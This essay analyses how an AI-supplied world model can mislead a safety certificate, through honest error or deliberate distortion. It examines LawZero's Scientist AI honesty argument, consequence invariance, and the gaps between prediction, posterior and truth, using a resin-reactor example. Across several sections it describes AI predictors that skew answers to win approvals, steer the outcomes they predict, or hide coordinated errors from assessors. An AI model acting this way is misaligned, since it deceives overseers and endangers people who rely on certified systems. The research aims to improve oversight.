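# Honest error and deliberate distortion in AI-supplied world models for safety certification

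## World models in safety certificates and the two ways they can mislead

A safety certificate for an AI system is a stated upper bound on the probability of a specified harm, together with the argument and evidence for that bound. Makers of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to meet comparable requirements. For an AI system that acts in the open world, the argument depends largely on a world model, which gives the probability of outcomes, including harms, for each action the system might take. Engineers can write a world model by hand when the system's surroundings are simple or well controlled. Otherwise, the model may have to come from a second AI system, the supplier. An assessor deciding whether to accept the certificate must then consider the supplier as well as the certified system, because the safety argument depends on the supplier's world model.

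### What a proof of safety covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave a common name and definition to a family of proposals for certificates of this kind. A guaranteed-safe system comes with three components. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable argument that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The strongest such argument is a formal proof for all inputs. A weaker one is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, and weaker still is an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing power grows. Under the definition, the world model should also cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, err towards including too much.

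According to the paper, testing can also support a bound. If a car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one per million miles. That inference no longer holds if the conditions change, for instance if other drivers get used to automated cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

An invented case, used throughout, shows what the components do. A chemical firm makes resin in stirred vessels, one batch at a time. The reaction gives off heat, and if the cooling jacket doesn't remove it fast enough, the pressure climbs past the vessel's rated limit. The firm wants a learned controller to operate the feed valve and the coolant pump. The assessor will agree only if there is a certificate that no more than 1 batch in 100,000 ends in overpressure. The firm's plants together run 10,000 batches a year. The controller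 has already run 20,000 batches in trials, with an operator ready to step in, and none ended in overpressure.

The specification caps the probability of exceeding the rated pressure at 1 in 100,000 per batch. To be 95% confident of meeting that cap from production records alone, the firm would need about 300,000 batches with no excess pressure, which would take thirty years. So the certificate needs a world model that gives the probability of each later pressure for every valve and pump setting and every state of the vessel. The verifier then has to use the model to show that the controller's choices stay under the cap.

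The vessel can still burst even if every line of that proof is correct, because the proof is about the modelled vessel. If the model has the wrong heat of reaction, or omits the possibility of a blocked coolant line, the proof will rest on that error. Dalrymple and colleagues express this dependence in a formula. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and the verifier has proved that the system satisfies its specification in the model, then one should believe that it will satisfy the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Say the controller makes 50 decisions per batch and ε is one in a million. The formula then allows about 5 failures in 100,000 batches, five times the limit, even though the verifier has proved that the modelled vessel never fails. To stay within the limit, ε would have to be about one in 5 million. The proof does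 not supply ε, and most of the difficulty discussed below is in finding a source for it.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 0 has no explicit model, and Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator. At Level 2, a learned system generates causal models, and people test whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the causal models in full, Level 4 requires formal verification that they are sound abstractions of physical law, and Level 5 drops the model and requires safety in every possible world. Engineers have written models by hand for aircraft controllers. According to the paper, hand-written models may not be accurate enough for systems that deal directly with human users, economies or ecosystems, in which case machine learning or some other automatic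 process must produce the model. Even a complete model of physics would leave gaps. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that physical laws don't determine. The thickness of the deposits inside the reactor's cooling jacket is another such fact.

Critics may object that the world is too complex for any sufficiently accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the bound can account for the model's uncertainty, that an AI able to execute dangerous long plans would show that accurate models are possible, and that every safety strategy rests on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. The last reply seems right, but its value depends on who can read the assumptions. An assessor can read a page of differential equations, but the assumptions of a Level 1 simulator are spread across the weights of a network. The argument from dangerous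 AI shows that a good model could exist, but this helps little if the only copy is inside a system that nobody trusts.

### Where the programme stands in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding an attempt to build this machinery. The programme began with the hope that demonstrations in safety-critical industries would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. That plan has since changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had cancelled the strand meant to train specialised AI systems for the work because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought many of the needed abilities would arrive without a dedicated team.

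His successor, Nora Ammann, set out the revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she moves the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme ends in late 2027. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's page for the £59 million programme, applications now centre on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects. The page also reports that the agency has dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, a category that includes reactor controllers. Earlier cyber-physical projects will continue to their scheduled end.

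ARIA gives the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence as its reasons. Software also suits the method best, because a program's "world" is largely a programming language and a processor, both of which people designed and documented. Nobody designed or documented the deposits in a cooling jacket. Ammann writes that as AI agents take over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully. For a certificate about the physical world, the supplier's model is the largest of those assumptions. Ammann also lists as an open question how much the programme can gain from AI helpers, since that depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

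### A supplier without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe proposal, has also suggested an AI system that could supply the world model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which answers questions. One intended use is as a guardrail that withholds an answer or action when its predicted risk of harm is too high. Bengio's non-profit LawZero is building the system. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say in *The Scientist AI* that the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for the project from the governments of Canada and Germany.

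The design starts by rewriting most text in the data as a record of who claimed what, a step called contextualization. "The jacket is clean" becomes "the maintenance contractor reported in March that the jacket was clean", and the system must infer whether it was clean. The Predictor, written Q, learns to answer questions with probabilities. A second component proposes explanations and lines of reasoning, and nobody has to trust it because the Predictor scores whatever it proposes. Training must satisfy consequence invariance, which means it never favours a Predictor for what its answers would cause once deployed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lists requirements for contextualization but does not yet give a finished algorithm.

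Using one AI to certify another looks circular. If the assessor distrusts the controller because nobody can follow a large network's reasoning, the same doubt applies to the AI that supplies the world model, and that AI is probably the more capable of the two. Certifying the supplier would require a model of the supplier and its surroundings, which somebody would also have to supply.

A small trusted program can check a proof from any source, because checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard. Fornasiere and colleagues borrow this division of labour when they set a trusted estimator over an untrusted generator. But no such program can check the estimator's own probabilities, because no file contains the vessel's true behaviour to compare with the model. Checking them requires measurement, and the firm wanted a world model because it could not measure events as rare as 1 in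 100,000.

At this point proponents offer the no-motive argument, that a supplier trained without goals has no reason to distort its world model. Bengio and colleagues support it with a theorem about how rarely training should produce a dangerous Predictor. If the argument holds, the regress stops at a system that the assessor need not suspect of working against her, though she still has to ask whether its world model is correct.

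### Honest error and deliberate distortion

Several groups have made similar but not identical distinctions. Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), separate misalignment from mistakes by what the AI system knows. In misalignment, the system does harm knowing that its developers did not intend it, whereas in a mistake it does not know that its output will lead to harm. One of their examples of a mistake is an AI that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment and leave mistakes largely to ordinary safety engineering.

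In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An honest system asserts only what it believes, while a truthful system avoids asserting falsehoods. An honest system can therefore still mislead people if its beliefs are false. Evans and colleagues prefer to set standards for truthfulness, partly because outsiders can check a statement against the world more easily than against a machine's beliefs.

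Under LawZero's definition, Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest when its answers are "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". They mean that the prior, the model class and the data determine the answers, and that no preference about the answers' effects influences them. The definition doesn't refer to knowledge or belief, and they say it "allows for fallibility". An honest Predictor can still be wrong because it has too little data, a bad prior or limited computing power, or because the truth lies outside everything it considers.

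This is the most usable of the three lines for an assessor, because it depends on how an answer came about and not on what a network "really thinks". An honest error is a wrong answer whose content was not selected for its effects on the world, and a deliberate distortion is one whose content was. Suppose the supplier puts the controller's overpressure rate at 0.4 in 100,000, well under the limit, when the true rate is 3 in 100,000. The certificate reads the same and the vessel is equally dangerous whatever the reason for the low figure. It is an honest error if the figure is low because none of the supplier's explanations includes a blocked coolant line, and a deliberate distortion if it is low because a low figure gets the controller approved.

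Distortion can be deliberate in this sense without anything inside the network resembling a human intention. It would be enough for training to have favoured Predictors whose answers led to approvals, because the surviving answers would then have the content they do because of their effects. The definitions do not cover everyone who handles the model. If a plant manager deletes the logs of near misses, the supplier may reach a wrong figure without any strategy, and its error is honest even though the manager acted dishonestly. Bengio and colleagues treat a prior or dataset that someone has engineered as a separate concern from the one their theorem addresses.

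The distinction matters even if the vessel bursts in both cases, because it changes where the assessor should expect wrong answers. Honest errors cluster where data are thin or explanations are poor, and she can often guess where that is. Distorted answers occur wherever they are useful to the AI, possibly including on the questions she thought to check. Telling the two apart requires separate tests.

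### Prior, posterior and calibration

LawZero wants the Predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior. Calculating a posterior starts with a list of possible explanations, called the hypothesis class. The prior gives each explanation a probability before any data come in. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the data under that explanation, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. A fixed prior and dataset determine exactly one posterior, regardless of anyone's preferences.

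Suppose the supplier considers only two explanations of the reactor. Either the cooling jacket stays clear and the controller overpressures 0.5 batches in 100,000, or deposits build up in the jacket and the rate is 10 in 100,000. The prior probability is 90% for the clear jacket and 10% for the fouled one. Averaging over both, the supplier would at first predict 1.45 overpressured batches in 100,000, which is above the limit.

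Taken at face value, the records show 20,000 trial batches without overpressure. The probability of such a run is about 90% with a clear jacket and about 14% with a fouled one. Bayes' rule then reduces the probability of a fouled jacket to 1.6%, and the predicted probability of overpressure in the next batch falls to 0.66 in 100,000, so the controller passes. Had the prior been split evenly between the two explanations, the same records would have left a 13% probability of a fouled jacket and a prediction of 1.7 in 100,000, and the controller would have failed. Neither prior is dishonest, but with so few batches against so rare an event, the data do not outweigh the prior, so the assessor needs to know which one the supplier used.

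Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events given a 10% chance should happen about a tenth of the time. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative, because someone who always quotes the long-run average is calibrated but tells the reactor operator nothing specific to tonight's batch. A posterior is guaranteed to be calibrated only on average over worlds drawn from its own prior, and the firm operates in a single world that was not drawn from the supplier's prior. A Predictor can therefore meet LawZero's standard of honesty by following its posterior closely and still state probabilities that do not match the plant's later records.

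### From the truth to the supplier's answer

There are now three probabilities for the same question, in the notation of Bengio and colleagues: P* is the unknown truth, P_n is the posterior after n examples, and Q is the Predictor's answer. One more helps to sort out the errors. Let P_∞ be the posterior after unlimited data of the same kind, provided that it settles down at all. "Of the same kind" means from the same sources, recorded in the same way, with the same blind spots. For any single question,

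|Q − P*| ≤ |Q − P_n| + |P_n − P_∞| + |P_∞ − P*|.

This is the triangle inequality, which holds for any four numbers, so it requires no assumptions about AI. It is useful because each term has a different cause.

| Gap | Size | Cause of an honest error |
|---|---|---|
| Computation gap | \|Q − P_n\| | Limited computing power: the network only approximates the posterior |
| Sample gap | \|P_n − P_∞\| | Too little data |
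| Lasting gap | \|P_∞ − P*\| | A hypothesis class without the truth in it, or data with a lasting slant |

In the reactor example, all rates are in overpressures per 100,000 batches. The posterior with the 90% prior gives a rate of 0.66, and the network's imperfect approximation of it gives 0.4. The true rate is 3 because coolant lines sometimes block, which neither of the supplier's explanations allows for. With unlimited data, the observed rate would be 3, which matches neither 0.5 nor 10 but fits 0.5 slightly better. Each further 100,000 batches would multiply the odds in favour of the clear jacket by about 1.7, so P_∞ is 0.5. The computation gap is 0.26, the sample gap 0.16 and the lasting gap 2.5. They add up to 2.92, but the actual error is 2.6 because the sample error is in the opposite direction to the other two and partly cancels them.

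Biased data can do the same damage even when the hypothesis class is good. If the operator at the trial opened a relief line whenever the pressure began to run away, but the log shows only that the batch finished normally, a million more such logs would omit her intervention too.

When reading the inequality for a certificate, the assessor has to measure each gap against the limit of 1 in 100,000. An error of 2.6 in 100,000 would go unnoticed in most forecasting, but here it is more than twice the whole allowance. She worries mainly about answers that are too low, because they can lead to the loss of a vessel, whereas an answer that is too high makes the firm give up a usable controller. A guardrail that uses Q to check each action has the same gaps.

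The inequality also shows which errors the no-motive argument can rule out. The prior and the data determine P_n and P_∞, so the supplier's wishes, if it had any, could not change them. A distortion by the supplier can only enter as a difference between Q and P_n. Honest approximation errors also fall in that gap, and more computing power should shrink them, but it does not reduce the other two gaps. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that their safety result holds relative to P_n rather than P*, and that their theorems leave open whether P_n recognises the relevant hazards. In the reactor example, a supplier with no motive and unlimited computing power would have answered 0.66, and the assessor would have approved a controller that fails three times as often as her limit allows.

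## Checking the claim that the supplier has no motive

Defenders of the no-motive argument accept that the supplier's answers, Q, will often differ from its posterior, P_n, because no network computes a posterior exactly. They deny that training would arrange those differences so that they combine to cause harm. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, compares the Predictor to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. But the Predictor is far more capable than a weather model, which can't read, so the assessor needs to know what keeps the Predictor just as indifferent.

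LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the worry with a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who has to predict how the team will do. Because he can affect the match and gains from a correct prediction, he could predict defeat and then play badly to make himself right. A supplier can also affect events if its figures determine whether a plant may use a controller. The Scientist AI design leaves that influence in place and tries to remove the gain from being right.

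### From the training target to the bound

Bengio and colleagues first require that the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, reach zero only when Q equals P_n on every question. The posterior is a suitable target because it involves no decision about what to report.

Consequence invariance restricts how training may approach that target. The loss, the update rule and the rule for choosing among saved versions must not favour a Predictor for what its answers would cause. Q may still learn to predict consequences, for example that a high risk figure would make the firm shut the plant, so long as training never prefers Predictors that get plants shut or keep them open. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) rules out both live and imagined feedback, since a network that modelled its own influence could otherwise lower its expected future errors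 by giving biased answers. What people observe after deployment may enter a later training run, but only as ordinary records in a larger dataset.

Bengio and colleagues also state this rule mathematically in the 2026 paper. Training is consequence-invariant if it stays the same when the labels of any two future events that are equally likely under the prior, such as heads and tails of a coin that has not been tossed, are swapped and the past is left unchanged. They prove that the posterior is invariant in the corresponding sense, because a swap changes neither the prior nor the dataset and so cannot change a probability calculated from the two. A loss that rewarded Predictors for bringing about heads would not be invariant, because swapping the labels would change which Predictors it rewarded.

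One of the paper's own examples shows the limits of this version's protection. A number moves up or down by one at each step, with odds that depend partly on the forecast Q releases. Swapping "up" and "down" mirrors the system around zero. A Predictor that respects the mirror cannot steer the number to +10 from both above and below, because it would have to pull just as hard towards −10. It could still hold the number at zero, which the mirror leaves unchanged. Bengio and colleagues call it a "critical caveat" that the strength of the protection depends on how many equally likely twins an event has, and they do not analyse that number. A burst vessel has no obvious twin that a short sentence could describe, so for the reactor the assessor should rely mainly on the plain-language rule, which she can check by reading the training code. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relation between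 the two versions to future work.

The Predictor is also stateless, meaning that the network keeps no notes between questions. This removes one way to carry out a plan over many answers. However, fixed weights can still produce the same slant every time, and the surrounding software may include earlier answers in the question.

That software, called the scaffold, applies the guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it gets two more probabilities from the Predictor: the chance of a specified harm H if the answer is released, and the chance if nothing is released. It converts both to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more. In LawZero's example, a user enters the claim that steps X, Y and Z will yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the claim a 55% chance of being true and gives a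 30% chance that releasing this figure leads to harm, so the scaffold returns no prediction. If the chance of harm were 1% with nothing released, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds by 3.7.

The guardrail is designed to take consequences into account explicitly, in code that people can audit. But both harm estimates come from the Predictor, so the guardrail misses any hazard that Q misses.

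With the guardrail in place, Bengio and colleagues can define a Predictor as dangerous if, over a whole deployment, the log-odds of H rise by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with what they would be if the Predictor never answered. People choose both H and A_safe, and the calculation uses P_n for the probability of H in both cases.

For the reactor, let H be the event that at least one of a year's 10,000 batches overpressures. Suppose that if the supplier releases no figure, an operator keeps control and 1 batch in a million overpressures, which makes the yearly chance about 1%. The assessor's cap of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a yearly chance of just under 10%. That increase raises the log-odds by 2.35, so her A_safe is 2.35. The definition doesn't refer to motive, so a Predictor whose errors lead to too many burst vessels is dangerous whether the errors come from a hidden goal or from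 a crude approximation.

Training involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of the data, so one design yields a whole distribution of possible Predictors. Sort these by loss into narrow bands. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band among freshly initialised networks, before any training. C_bad is a factor that limits how much training can raise the dangerous share within any band. The theorem then holds at every step of training:

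probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The bound follows from writing the probability on the left as a sum over bands. Each term is the chance that training ends in a band times the share of Predictors it leaves there that are dangerous. By the definitions of the two factors, each share is at most C_bad × R_shell. The chances of ending in each band add up to one, so the sum is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

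Suppose the dangerous share starts at no more than one in a million in every band, and training multiplies it by at most 50. Then no more than 1 training run in 20,000 should end in a dangerous Predictor. Only a drift towards danger among networks of equal loss weakens this bound, so training can move networks from very high to very low loss without weakening it.

As the paper says, the theorem is algebraic once one grants the limit on enrichment, its term for what C_bad measures. For readers who won't grant that limit, the paper offers a fallback that doesn't need C_bad. With enough computing power, Q approaches P_n, and its risk approaches that of the posterior. But every actual training run stops short of convergence, and for those runs the case depends on two numbers that nobody has measured.

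### How rare dangerous Predictors are

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 initially healthy users over a long period, the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical turns of conversation for each user, or 10,000 turns in total. Suppose 1% of the Predictors in a loss band make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000.

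According to the paper, the theorem does not assume independence, and the figure only gives a sense of scale. But a single shared cause can make the full set of errors far more likely. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 has learned a version of "harm" that leaves out slow-growing dependence on the chatbot, and therefore misjudges all 10,000 critical turns. The rest make independent errors at a rate of about 0.9%, so each single error still occurs in 1% of Predictors. But 1 in 1,000 now makes all 10,000 errors. An assessor who looked only at the error rate for single turns could not distinguish this case from one in which all errors are independent.

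One should expect a neural network's errors to share causes, because the same weights produce all its answers. In the reactor, every answer about a hot afternoon in the last month before cleaning depends on the network's single internal estimate of how fast deposits build up. If that estimate is too low, thousands of answers will be too low together.

An appendix to the 2026 paper gives a more careful, geometric argument. It represents the disagreement between Q and P_n as an arrow in a space with one axis for each question. The arrow's length is roughly the loss, and its direction shows where the errors are. The errors cause harm only if the arrow leans towards the few axes that matter for H. In a space with very many dimensions, a random arrow hardly ever leans noticeably towards a small chosen set of axes.

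Suppose there are a million questions, 10,000 of them critical, so that a random arrow has about 1% of its squared length on the critical axes. If 2% is enough for harm, the formula in the appendix puts the dangerous share at no more than about 10^-850. Now suppose that the million answers vary in only 1,000 independent ways, 10 of which matter for harm. The percentages are the same, but the bound rises to 14%. The paper acknowledges this weakness in general terms, saying that the rarity can collapse if harmful errors line up with directions in which the loss hardly changes. Experiments are needed to find out how many independent ways a trained Predictor's answers can vary.

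Bengio and colleagues limit the coordination argument to harms "unlikely to result from a single mistaken prediction", unless that prediction is very far off. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, calls the result "not an absolute guarantee" and says it does not cover "one-off honest mistakes", among other things. The firm's certificate could depend on one such mistake. If the supplier states a single overpressure rate for the controller and that figure is too low, that one error puts the vessel at risk, and the independence calculation gives a probability of 1% instead of 10^-20,000.

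### Random networks and trained networks

In his 2025 talk, Bengio illustrated an earlier form of the counting argument with the game of Go. If only 1 move in 100 is good enough at each turn and a game takes about 100 moves, a random player makes a winning sequence of moves with probability 10^-200. He concluded that Predictors able to steer the world towards a goal must be similarly rare, and that training is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

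Yet computers play Go better than any human, even though good players are rare among random ones, because engineers rewarded the programs for winning. So a small R_shell protects the assessor only if training gives no comparable help to dangerous Predictors. In the theorem, this condition concerns the size of C_bad, and the argument relies on the absence of a motive to meet it.

A sceptic may doubt that counting random networks reveals anything about trained ones. Nearly all functions that fit a training set perfectly give nonsense on new inputs, so a simple count would predict that large networks never generalise. They generalise well because training is much more likely to produce some functions than others. Some writers on AI risk have also used counting to reach the opposite conclusion to Bengio's. They argue that a great many different hidden goals would lead a network to behave well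 in training, so most well-behaved networks should have one. The result therefore depends a good deal on what one counts.

The 2026 paper partly answers this objection by weighting functions according to the distribution that the initialisation procedure produces, rather than equally, and comparing only networks with the same loss. Any further bias from training is counted in C_bad. This answers the crude form of the objection, but most of the difficulty now lies in quantities that are very hard to observe. A freshly initialised network almost never predicts anything well, so in the low-loss bands, where a finished Predictor would be, R_shell is a ratio of two tiny probabilities, and nobody can estimate it by drawing networks at random.

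C_bad has to cover every bias in training towards some equally accurate networks over others, and some of those biases may favour dangerous models even when training gives no signal about consequences. Training tends to produce simple solutions, and a model of a cooling system that leaves out blockages is simpler than one that includes them. If the two fit the training data about equally well, the bias towards simplicity favours the model without blockages, and relying on that model lets the vessel burst.

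Bengio and colleagues expect the exponent of such enrichment to be of the same order as the number of coordinated errors, and not to grow with the far larger number of possible questions. For 10,000 errors, the factor could be e^10,000, or roughly 10^4,343. The independence figure of 10^-20,000 would still be negligible after multiplying by this factor, but the factor would more than cancel the 10^-850 from the geometric example. The argument therefore requires numbers for rarity and enrichment, or at least evidence that one greatly exceeds the other for the specific harm.

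Another worry is that a network trained only to predict might develop an inner optimiser, an internal process that searches for answers serving some end that training never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that the origin of the errors doesn't matter, because an inner optimiser could do harm only through a coordinated pattern of departures from P_n, which they have argued is rare and increases the loss. They add that explanations the system can put into words are open to audit, but concede that beliefs it cannot verbalise might escape. Part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents, therefore remains unsolved.

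The reply is weaker than it looks, because an inner optimiser is an extreme case of a shared cause. A compact mechanism that makes dangerous controllers look safe could produce 10,000 coordinated errors as easily as ten. Whether training would correct them depends on how much they increase the loss, which can be very little for rare harms. Suppose the posterior probability of overpressure is 3 in 100,000 and the network gives 0.4 in 100,000. Under the logarithmic score, a common training loss, the expected penalty is about 0.000034. Few people would call it dangerous to answer 51% when the posterior is 50%, yet the expected penalty for that error is about 0.0002, nearly six times as large.

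LawZero argues that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, because the training objective penalises the miscalibration that causing harm would require. This seems right for common events, but for events as rare as 1 in 100,000 it holds only if training gives such questions extra weight or uses a loss that is sensitive to ratios. The paper requires a minimum share of training for safety-relevant questions. The size of that share is a design parameter, and the assessor should ask to see it.

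### Predictions that change what they predict

The footballer's trick requires an outcome that can still be influenced after it is predicted, and many useful predictions are about such outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A prediction of 90% therefore leads to extra care and a true risk of 20%, while a prediction of 20% leads to no extra care and a true risk of 90%. No single number is correct, and a predictor that engineers keep retraining on the results would swing back and forth across the threshold.

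Suppose instead that training finds the answer with the best expected score. Under squared error, that answer is exactly 70%, the closest the predictor can get to 90% without triggering the extra care. Its expected penalty is 0.13, against more than 0.4 for any answer above the threshold. The most accurate single forecast therefore leaves the patient with a 90% risk of death. A predictor with no ill will can still arrive at this forecast if its score depends on what happens after it answers.

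Consequence invariance rules out that kind of score. A Predictor trained towards P_n on a fixed dataset scores no better when a patient goes untreated. But the scaffold still has to release a figure, and Bengio and colleagues ask that this figure still match the Predictor's forecast once that forecast accounts for the figure's release. They note that several figures may meet this condition, or none, in which case the scaffold may release the one that comes closest. In the intensive-care unit, no figure meets it. The closest is again 70%, which is 20 points from the resulting risk, whereas any figure above the threshold is at least 50 points away.

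Whether the guardrail stops this answer depends on what staff do when they receive no prediction. If they give no extra care, the patient's risk of death is 90% either way, so the log-odds do not rise and the scaffold releases the 70% figure. If they give extra care by default, releasing the figure raises the log-odds of death by 3.6, enough to exceed any reasonable threshold. The authors say their framework assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, so somebody has to check that assumption for each use.

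A better remedy is for the predictor to give a risk for each action, 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The forecast affected the patient only through the choice of treatment, so both numbers can be correct once the treatment is fixed. Scientist AI should be able to supply them, since its training includes questions about interventions. The reactor's world model has the same form. It gives the probability of overpressure for each valve and pump setting and doesn't forecast what the operator will do after reading it.

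Hudson shows that conditional predictions are not enough if the predictor's score depends on how things turn out. An outcome with a 90% chance is easier to predict than one with a 20% chance, so the predictor scores better when the patient goes untreated. Its best strategy is to predict a 90% chance without treatment and a higher chance with it, which makes treatment look useless. The unit then withholds treatment, so the false prediction is never tested.

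Hudson's remedy is to give each of two or more predictors a score equal to its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. An outcome that is easier to predict then raises everyone's accuracy equally, so no predictor's score improves. If one overstates the risk of treatment, another can state 20%, change the unit's decision and gain at the first one's expense. He proves that, if the predictors know the true probabilities, honest reporting is an equilibrium and the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. In toy-environment experiments, training on this score made predictions more accurate and could remove manipulation that models had already learned.

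Consequence invariance keeps outcome-based scores out of training, while Hudson's scheme makes such scores less harmful if someone uses them anyway. That may well happen, because Hudson lists several ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence without being trained to. These include an inner search of the kind already discussed and selection from outside the training run, such as economic competition. If the chemical firm tries three suppliers and keeps the one whose world models get the most controllers approved, it has selected for consequences, even if each supplier followed the rule perfectly.

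### What the assessor must see

Some steps of the safety case are theorems, others are plausible arguments, and several are requirements a builder must meet. The table sorts them by type and gives the evidence an assessor could reasonably demand for each step.

| Step | Standing | What the assessor must see |
|---|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved | The prior and the dataset, both fixed before training began |
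| Only the posterior has zero loss | Design requirement | The loss function and the weight it gives to rare harms |
| Training contains no signal about consequences | Design requirement; formal link still open | The full training code, and a record of every version the builder or buyer discarded, with reasons |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every loss (small R_shell) | Argued | A search for shared causes of error that affect many safety answers |
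| Training does not favour them (small C_bad) | Assumed, with supporting arguments | Tests for features of training that predict danger among networks of equal loss |
| The bound C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad | Numerical estimates of both factors for the harm in question |
| The guardrail keeps total risk within A_safe when Q equals P_n | Assumed | A risk budget for the whole deployment and a safe default when the scaffold withholds an answer |
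| The prior and data are neutral | Assumed | Who chose them, and how |

The guardrail checks one answer at a time, while A_safe applies to the whole deployment, so many small permitted rises can add up to a large one. If log-odds added, a risk budget of 2.35 spread over 10,000 answers would allow each a rise of about 0.0002, which is probably too small for the Predictor to estimate. The paper states that a concrete deployment must establish how the local and total risks relate, and it leaves the methods for future work.

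Tests can count against the argument much more easily than for it. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors from independent starting points and having red teams look for dangerous ones in narrow loss bands. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would prove little. If an assessor examined 3,000 independently trained Predictors from one band and found no dangerous one, she could be 95% confident that the share of dangerous Predictors among those trained in that band was below about 1 in 1,000. This would take 3,000 full training runs. The definition of danger also depends on a posterior that nobody can compute exactly, so in practice she would have to test for a substitute. Bengio and colleagues accept that such probes cannot certify a small R_shell and that certification needs structural arguments.

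As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a complete Predictor. LawZero proposed experiments when it released the paper in July but reported no results from them. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded, as building the system. Unpublished prototypes may well exist, but an assessor can't base a certificate on them.

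She should also find out whether the builder started from a pre-trained language model. The safety case assumes a Predictor trained from scratch on data that separate claims from facts, and the paper says explicitly that the Predictor does not start as a pre-trained language model. Fine-tuning an existing model would be cheaper, and the authors think such experiments could provide useful comparisons. But R_shell would then describe networks that had already learned to imitate people, including their goals, so the argument that R_shell is small would no longer apply.

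### Danger under the posterior

Even a complete set of such evidence would not cover hazards that the posterior does not reflect. The definition of danger uses P_n because nobody has access to P*, so these hazards do not count as dangers.

In the reactor example, the posterior predicts 0.66 overpressures in 100,000 batches, and the true rate is 3. If the supplier releases its figure of 0.4 and the assessor approves the controller, the chance of at least one overpressure in a year is about 6% under the posterior, a log-odds rise of 1.8 over leaving the operator in charge. This is within the limit of 2.35, so the Predictor is not classed as dangerous. The true chance is 26%, a rise of 3.55, which is well above the limit. More evidence about C_bad and R_shell would not change the classification, because both factors include only Predictors classed as dangerous under the posterior.

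The verdict also depends on the prior. If the supplier had started with the evenly split prior, the yearly chance of an overpressure under its posterior would be about 12%, a rise of 2.65. A Predictor that answered 0.4 and got the controller approved would then count as dangerous, even though the answer, the approval and the vessel are unchanged.

The theorem can therefore give the assessor some protection against a supplier that departs from its own posterior in a harmful pattern, provided she accepts the arguments about rarity and enrichment. But a Predictor that matches its posterior exactly will pass every check in the table, even if that posterior leaves out blocked coolant lines.

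## Checking whether the truth is among the hypotheses

Bayes' rule can only move probability between explanations already in the hypothesis class. The reactor's supplier never listed a blocked coolant line, so that explanation has zero probability however many batches the firm runs. This is misspecification, meaning that no hypothesis in the class is true, and statisticians regard it as the usual situation. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, writes that the assumptions behind a posterior are "almost never satisfied in practice". More data reduce the influence of a bad prior but generally don't fix a misspecified model.

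### Settling on the nearest wrong explanation

With enough data, a posterior usually settles on the explanation nearest to the truth. "Nearest" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an explanation P_θ it is

D(P* ‖ P_θ) = the average of log P*(x) − log P_θ(x), over data x that the truth generates.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much better, on average, the truth predicts the data than the explanation does. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and it is zero only when the truth and the explanation agree.

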